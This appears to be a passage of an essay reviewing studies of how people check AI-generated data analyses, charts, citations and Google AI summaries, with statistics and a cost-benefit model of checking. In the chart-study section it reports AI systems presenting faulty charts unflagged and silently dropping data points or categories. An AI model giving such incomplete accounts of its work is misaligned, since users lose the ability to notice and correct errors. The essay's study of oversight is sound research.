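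In ordinary work, few people may read the code. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 visualisation practitioners described how they check a language model's output. Eight mentioned looking for visible errors, five mentioned spot checks and five mentioned descriptive statistics such as the minimum and maximum. Four ran the code, and two read through it.

### What marketing staff saw without the code

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed participants none of the code. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Ten took the first survey and 18 took the second. They read plain-language descriptions of how an AI had carried out eight tasks on 27 weeks of data from a fictional television company, and listed any shortcomings.

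The researchers used mistakes that the model, Llama 3.1 70B, made on its own, rather than planting errors. This model is far weaker than current ones. They identified at least one flaw in each answer and edited the descriptions where necessary to match the code.

Participants had good reasons to be suspicious of the AI. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it.

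Despite this, participants did not consistently find any of the flaws in the first survey. Many were noticed by only one person, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Technical language did not stop people from criticising the analyses, since 72% of the flaws they found involved technical content. But some objections were mistaken. For example, one manager wanted to use more data for testing a model than for training it. Every answer contained a flaw, so the study could not measure how often people would object to a sound analysis.

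Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to see in paragraphs of text, and that people accepted them because they could not think of alternatives. The second survey therefore used two new formats. One divided the description into separate steps, and the other added two alternatives to the AI's decisions at each step. Each participant saw four answers in each format.

Only one flaw was noticed much more often in the separate steps than in the original paragraphs. The task was to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the paragraphs, eight of nine in the separate steps, and four of nine when the alternatives were added. These groups are so small that neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.14 between paragraphs and steps, and 0.13 between the two new formats,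 by Fisher's exact test).

The alternatives had mixed effects elsewhere. People who saw them found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but those flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may encourage people to think harder in general. On three other tasks, including the one about prices, people who saw only the steps found more flaws.

One of those three tasks shows why a technical alternative may not help. The AI chose a model for predicting sales and reported a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual values) of about 133,936,095. Taking the square root gives a typical error of roughly 11,600 in the units of the sales figures. A manager would need to know the average sales to judge whether that is large. One of the alternatives was R-squared, which runs from 0% to 100% and is easier to interpret.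 It was a direct clue to the problem, but a user would need some idea of what both measures do to recognise that.

These alternatives also came without results, unlike those in a path map, so the marketing staff had to imagine how another method would change the answer.

Participants were better at noticing errors in an analysis than omissions. When the AI added new variables to help predict sales, nobody named others that it should have included. Most participants also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored seasonal effects. Marketing staff know that holidays affect sales, but they did not apply that knowledge to the AI's analysis.

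Another unnoticed choice was an assumption in the strict sense. The AI was asked to maximise sales by adjusting factors such as advertising "within reasonable ranges". It took "reasonable" to mean the range in the past data, so it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent in the past. Every participant in the first survey missed this. Readers don't need statistics to see that a company could increase its budget, but they have to recognise the limit as a choice before they can ask whether it suits the business.

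### Trusting a chart because it looks clear

People trying to learn something from data have even less reason to look for hidden choices. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people aged 18 to 30 with no training or professional experience in data science or chart design. Each used ChatGPT for three tasks with data about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best. They had no time limit and wrote down three to five insights per task.

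The 60 sessions produced 178 charts. Three researchers with experience in chart design judged 22 unusable and found that another 20 supported little or only trivial interpretation. ChatGPT presented all 42 without flagging any as faulty. Twenty-six sessions had at least one of these charts, a factually incorrect insight in the participant's notes, or both.

Participants wrote down between 180 and 300 insights, of which 11 were incorrect. They had not copied any of these 11 from ChatGPT. Ten came from charts with design problems, which apparently led participants to misread them.

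Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data in all 60 sessions. These mostly involved asking ChatGPT for its formulas or how it had combined values. Eight participants expressed doubts about its output but rarely acted on them. On average, participants rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5. Lee and colleagues do not report how often people accepted faulty charts.

Interviews suggest two reasons for this trust. Seven participants took ChatGPT's ability to follow instructions as a sign of reliability, and eight trusted charts that looked clear. One described a chart as clear and easy to understand, although the charts in that person's sessions had an average of 2.4 design flaws each. Neither reason is strong evidence that the analysis is sound. A system can follow every instruction and still make a poor choice about something the request left open, and a neat chart can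 display the result.

Two participants received almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time, but with opposite trends. ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other. Both charts can be correct if the number of films changes, and neither would look wrong by itself. For example, if ten films earn $50 million each in one year and twenty earn $40 million each in a later year, the total rises from $500 million to $800 million while the average falls. Someone interested in the size of the industry needs the total, while someone deciding whether to fund a film would probably learn more from the average.

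Even when participants noticed a problem, they often could not fix it. Eleven of their 16 attempts to remove visual clutter failed, partly because asking for one change could alter the rest of the chart. One participant said that a single adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart".

Better chart design would remove some of these problems but not the hidden choices. Lee and colleagues gave the opening request from each session to two other systems. Gemini's charts averaged 0.72 design flaws and Claude's 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's first charts. But Claude often left out data points without noting it, and Gemini gave no reason for excluding certain film genres. Participants in the main study had mostly tried to verify a chart when something looked wrong. If later systems draw better charts but still hide these choices, people may see fewer reasons to check them.

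### Automatic and manual checks of the same claim

People with more experience with data may use charts to test an AI instead of trusting the charts it draws. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser extension for checking an article against its data. All had a university degree, and most reported considerable experience with charts and AI tools.

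The extension offered four tools. Auto Check wrote and ran code to test a claim, then gave a verdict with its reasons. AI Chat answered questions and could analyse the data. Table Explorer let people sort and filter the data themselves, and Chart Builder let them make charts. The researchers based the article on a dataset of 1,724 films and included six test claims, of which three were true, two were misleading and one could not be settled from the data.

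Nine participants usually started with an AI tool and then confirmed its answer with a chart or table. Six started with the data and used AI as a supplement. Four ran both kinds of check in parallel and compared the results. These were tendencies, and many participants changed their approach between claims. One participant who had started with AI switched mainly to charts after Auto Check gave a wrong verdict.

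Participants submitted 133 verdicts, of which 95 were "verified", 23 "misleading" and 15 "unverifiable". These totals don't measure accuracy, because participants chose which claims to check and the researchers knew the correct answers only for the six test claims. The researchers scored the 79 verdicts on those six claims.

| Known answer | Verdicts scored | Participants correct | Auto Check correct |
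|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 42 (93%) | 44 (98%) |
| Misleading | 29 | 15 (52%) | 12 (41%) |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0 |
| All | 79 | 60 (76%) | 56 (71%) |

Someone who marked every claim as verified would have scored 57%. Participants rarely rejected a true claim, but they caught only about half of the misleading ones. They were almost as confident when they called a claim misleading (6.3 out of 7) as when they called it verified (6.6).

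One misleading claim caused most of the mistakes. It was that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, because dramas had the highest average rating on the film website IMDb. The statistic is true, and a chart of average ratings would confirm it, but a high rating doesn't prove what all audiences prefer. For example, people who dislike dramas may never watch or rate them. A chart of the ratings cannot show this, so the reader has to question what the ratings measure.

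That claim is also a problem for people who wait until several tools agree, as ten participants did. Auto Check and AI Chat both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so they could easily make the same mistake. A participant's own chart is more independent, but it will agree with them if all three address average ratings but not preferences.

Making a chart also takes skill. One participant found it "too much of a mental task". Nguyen-Truong and colleagues observed that people who struggled with charts had to rely on the AI tools, even though they trusted those tools less.

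### Which knowledge reveals a wrong assumption

An assumption display can show readers a choice made in an analysis, but they still have to work out whether that choice is wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals working with an AI coding agent. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The instructions stated the main difficulty, which was that the data did not record who had left.

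Without intervention, the agent made up that missing information from other columns and then used the same columns to predict it, an error statisticians call label leakage. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as a leaver, then predict leavers from their hours and meetings. Such a model's measured accuracy can exceed 90%, but the model has learned only the agent's own rule.

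Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of them made this fault without noticing it. These were four of the six who rated their data science expertise highly and seven of the nine who rated it lower. Only two people in the study, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it. Afterwards, eight of the 20 participants could not say whether the original data recorded who had left, although they had read the instructions.

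Expertise helped only the people who used it. Experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, and the other participants averaged 22%. But three of the eight experts left most of the work to the agent and scored zero. Two participants without that expertise tried to compensate by having AI agents check or critique the work, but both finished complete reports that contained the leakage.

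In a separate exercise without AI, Ma and colleagues asked participants to evaluate a flawed report on how using a software tool related to collaboration. The report stated that people who had not adopted the tool were excluded, and 70% of participants objected to this choice. Nobody noticed that the report discussed what a negative correlation would mean, although the actual correlation was practically zero (−0.005). Participants were much better at criticising a stated choice than at comparing the text with its evidence. This supports putting assumptions into words, at least when readers can tell that a choice is bad.

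Coding skill helps people check that a program does what its description says, for example when a system lists "blank ratings: ignored" but the code counts them as zero. It does not show whether ignoring blanks was a good idea, and the experienced Python users in the Toronto and Microsoft experiment still needed 31 hints in 108 attempts. People also do not always need to know the language the AI used. One participant in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* had never used Python but knew SQL, a language for querying databases, so they worked out the steps in SQL and compared them with the AI's explanation and code comments. The researchers concluded that knowing common operations, such as filtering and grouping, matters more than knowing Python.

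Statistical knowledge helps people notice choices that make a result meaningless or change what it measures, such as label leakage or the switch from an average to a total. It applies in any subject, so a statistician who knows nothing about films could still ask whether the chart showed an average or a total. But people can have this knowledge and not use it, as the experts who missed the leakage did, especially when an agent produces a finished report faster than anyone can read it.

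Domain knowledge can reveal that a defensible choice is wrong for a particular case. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes an AI system that tried to reproduce a genomics study. The system put genes in the wrong functional categories and chose unsuitable statistical tests until a biologist corrected it. The researchers believe several of these errors would probably have passed as valid without an expert. This is one case with no comparison group, and correcting the tests took statistical as well as biological knowledge. The marketing staff who overlooked seasonal effects also had domain knowledge, but they had to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of analysis.

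None of these studies gave the same faults to people who differed in only one kind of knowledge, so they cannot show which of the three kinds matters most. That probably depends on the assumption. The manager with the customer survey needs to know only her company's rule to see that "blank ratings: ignored" is wrong, provided she understands the wording. If the line said "null values removed before aggregation", she might not realise that the rule applied. To judge "rating of 1: dropped as an outlier", she would also need to know some statistics.

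## How often people use the checks they are given

An assumption display can fail because people check badly or do not check at all. Most participants described so far had the evidence in front of them and a reason to examine it, but a manager at work can ignore the line "blank ratings: ignored", even if it is clear. Most of the evidence on how often people skip a check is about citations, which search engines and chatbots already show to the public.

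### References that people rarely open

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use mid-2025 versions of nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions included why leaves change colour in the fall and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers told participants to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but gave no instructions about references. They logged how often participants clicked on or hovered over a reference. Hovering opens a preview in most of the systems.

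Rates of hovering over and clicking on references were highest for ChatGPT, at only about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even with Qwen, whose references had the lowest accuracy scores of the nine systems.

The paper does not specify what these percentages are shares of, so they could reflect different amounts of checking. If ChatGPT's 12% is a share of answers, participants opened a source for about one answer in eight. If it is a share of references, they opened about one per answer, because ChatGPT gave 9.5 references on average. The sample is also very small, and a student who already knows why leaves change colour has little reason to open a source.

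Two larger experiments tested whether a better layout would help. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to write a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot. Most participants never opened a source. The average number of clicks per person ranged from 0.32, with previews that appeared on hovering, to 0.85, with a list that people had to expand.

In the second experiment of *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people had to watch a tutorial on finding and verifying the chatbot's sources. They also had to cite at least four sources in their essays.

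| Average per person | List to expand | Preview on hovering | List below each answer | Sidebar beside the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Time reading sources | 69 seconds | 23 seconds | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People opened more sources than in the first experiment, perhaps because of the tutorial or the rule about citing. But with every layout, they cited more sources than they opened. People hovered over the always-visible cards about five times as often, although some of these hovers were probably accidental, since the cursor crosses a card more often when cards fill more of the screen. People may also have read the previews instead of the sources. A card with a title, a website and a short extract can be enough to choose a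 citation, but it rarely shows whether the source supports the claim.

### Clicks from Google's AI summaries

In 2024, Google began placing AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. Of their 68,879 distinct searches, 12,593 produced a summary.

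| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same data, found that the differences in the last two rows remained after accounting for the type of query and each person's habits. The 1% may be somewhat too low. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary and reran the searches in April, so some summaries may have differed from the ones people saw.

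Unlike these records, a newer experiment can show that the summaries caused the drop in clicks. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. For one group, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered a summary, this group averaged 0.61 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.38 for people who saw the summary. On other searches, the groups behaved almost identically. Removing the summaries did not change how people rated their search experience.

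In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside the summaries received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to the 0.38 clicks per search, people clicked about three citations per 100 summaries. That is more than Pew found, but still very few.

People who click a link are not always checking the summary, and those who don't click are not always careless. Someone who wants a shop's opening hours may reasonably stop at the summary. But people who open a website to find an answer can also notice a mistake or a qualification they were not looking for, and the experiment shows that AI summaries remove some of those opportunities.

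### Why surveys give much higher figures

Most people say they check AI output when researchers ask them. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they cross-checked AI output against an external source. The title refers to the extra work people do when an AI system is poorly suited to their language, internet connection or other circumstances. The researchers recruited through social media and through university and professional networks. About 95% of respondents were under 35, 85% had higher education and 79% used AI every day, so the figure does not describe Kenyans and Nigerians in general.

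It also counts people, whereas Pew's 1% counts visits. Oyemike and colleagues classified anyone who reported using an external source as a verifier, whether that person checked every answer or one a month. Suppose that each visit to a page with an AI summary has an independent 1% chance of leading to a cited source. After 200 such visits, the share of people who had opened at least one source would be:

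1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

87% of people could truthfully report having opened a source even if the logged rate for the same behaviour was 1%. Some people click often and others never do, so the share would be lower than 87%, but still far above 1%.

The choice of whom to count can change a survey result just as much. According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who use AI chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder reports 4% from the same 2026 survey and says in a heading that almost nobody clicks through. The lower figure is a share of all respondents, and the two figures together imply that about one in ten of them gets news from chatbots.

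Logs and surveys also differ in what they count as a check. Google was the most common checking tool in Kenya and Nigeria, used by 64.5% of respondents. If someone doubted an AI summary and ran a second search, Pew's records would show continued searching, not a click on a source. Logs don't record checks against memory or with a colleague. *SearchLog* (2026), which describes a tool for recording searches in more detail, notes that click logs also miss whatever people read on the results page.

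These explanations don't account for the whole discrepancy. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click the links, and another 37% said they sometimes do. The survey covered several countries and Pew's data came only from the United States, but "always or often" is still hard to reconcile with 1% of visits. Some respondents may have included ordinary search results, or remembered the times they clicked better than the times they didn't. Oyemike and colleagues acknowledge that people may also exaggerate careful habits because checking sounds responsible.

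### Stakes, suspicion and reminders

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,503 Americans that a research agency conducted in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always", and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

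Many respondents said, in their own words, that they checked because they knew AI makes mistakes or had caught one before. Others checked when the topic was important or work-related, or when a mistake might embarrass them in front of a client. Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when they are suspicious may skip the check when an error is hard to spot.

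Many of the people who didn't check considered the task unimportant or trusted the AI. Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew. Others objected to the time checking took, and one respondent wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". The same person asked for quick and easy ways to check, so the objection was partly to the effort.

The survey also asked people to highlight words they liked or disliked in sample notices. In one notice, people who liked "Verify the results" outnumbered those who disliked it by four to one, compared with 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Seventy percent of respondents already believed that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so that warning gave most of them no new information. The exercise measured only which words people liked, so even a popular reminder may not make anyone check. Several respondents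 wanted to know how to double-check. A note such as "This average ignores one blank rating" would give the manager something specific to look at.

### When a check is worth making

The objection about defeating the purpose of AI has some force. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its own cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss from leaving the error in place, and c is the effort the check takes.

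Suppose the manager has a summary with a 5% chance of being wrong for her purposes, and an error would take her two hours to correct later. She could recalculate everything from the survey data, which takes ten minutes and reveals 80% of errors, or read a line of assumptions, which takes ten seconds but reveals only 25%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the factors interact.

| | Recalculate from the data | Read the assumptions |
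|---|---|---|
| Expected saving (p × d × L) | 0.05 × 0.80 × 120 = 4.8 minutes | 0.05 × 0.25 × 120 = 1.5 minutes |
| Cost of the check (c) | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Worth making? | No | Yes |
| Chance of error needed to justify it | 10.4% | 0.6% |

The last row, c ÷ (d × L), is the chance of an error above which each check is worthwhile. The manager should recalculate only if she thinks that chance is above 10.4%, but reading the line is worthwhile at anything above 0.6%. A check that takes seconds but misses more errors can therefore be more useful than a thorough one that people don't have time to do.

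An interface can make checking easier by putting the assumption beside the number it affects, so that the reader does not have to open a panel. Designers cannot control other obstacles, such as a poor internet connection. In a survey by Oyemike and colleagues, people with slow or weak connections reported checking less often than others (80.7% against 87.2%), although the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that this is because checking also relies on the connection.

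Designers can increase d by making an error easier to recognise. Links between phrases in medical summaries and doctors' notes did this, and showing the result under a different assumption could do the same. If a display shows only the assumption, d is low for readers who cannot think of an alternative.

The loss from an error, L, depends mostly on what the reader does next, but designers can choose when an interface shows an assumption. The aquarium agent could have shown "price for state residents" just before it bought the tickets, when a wrong assumption would soon cost the teacher money. If the tickets were easy to cancel, L would be smaller and the teacher could reasonably check less.

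People decide whether to check an output based on their estimate of p, the chance of an error, and the output's appearance affects that estimate. If the true chance is 15%, recalculating would take the manager ten minutes and save her 14.4 on average. But if a fluent, tidy summary makes her think the chance is only 5%, she will skip a check that was worth making. An interface can correct this by marking the figures that the system estimated or gave low confidence.

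Usage data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Anthropic (2026) classified 9,830 conversations with its Claude models for its *AI Fluency Index*. When Claude produced something such as a document or an app, people gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have checked less in the conversation because the output looked finished, because precision mattered less in those tasks, or because they tested the result elsewhere.

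An average based on an assumption that doesn't fit looks as plausible as any other, so the manager needs to see the assumption without asking for it.

Under the formula, skipping a check can also make sense for one person but harm others. The manager counts her own two hours, but she may not consider the harm to staff and customers if the company changes its customer service because of a wrong average. Better AI models will lower p, which makes each check less worthwhile, so a larger share of the remaining errors will go unchecked. People who still check may also miss a larger share of the errors, as the students did when cancerous cells were rare.

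### What laboratory detection rates leave out

Many of the experiments in earlier sections removed this decision from participants. Kazemitabaar and colleagues told people that their job was to find the AI's mistakes, Virk and Liu paid bonuses to the best performers, and Irons and colleagues excluded results from people who had not opened enough of the evidence. These are sensible ways to find out what a check can do when people use it. Its effect in ordinary use also depends on how often they do:

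share of errors caught = u × d₁ + (1 − u) × d₀

In this formula, u is the share of wrong outputs that people check, d₁ is the detection rate when they check, and d₀ is the detection rate when they don't. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had a whole article caught about 74% of wrong answers. Suppose people who never open the source catch 10% from general knowledge. If readers opened the source for only 12% of wrong answers, they would catch about 18% overall. If they opened it for 1%, they would catch about 11%, barely more than without a source.

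A design that reveals fewer errors can help people catch more of them if they use it more often. For example, a detailed panel might reveal 80% of errors when opened, but people might open it for only 10% of wrong outputs. A short line might reveal only 50% of errors, but people might read it for 60% of wrong outputs. If people catch 10% of the errors in outputs they don't check, they would catch 17% of all errors with the panel and 34% with the line. A laboratory experiment that made everyone use the design they were given would favour the panel.

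Click rates from existing products are only a rough guide to u. People who check when something looks odd will check wrong outputs more often than correct ones, so the rate across all outputs understates u for obvious errors. Plausible errors prompt much less of this extra checking. Asking people to judge accuracy does not guarantee that they will use the evidence. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study had that task and still seldom opened a reference.

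A field experiment could measure both parts at once. Agarwal and Sen changed what people saw in their normal browsing, and over 95% of participants in the two main groups noticed no change or were unsure. A company could show assumptions to a random half of the people who use its AI summaries. Researchers would then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who never looked at the display, just as medical trials count patients who did not take their pills. They would also need to find out which summaries were wrong for their readers, for example by asking each manager beforehand how the company treats blank ratings.
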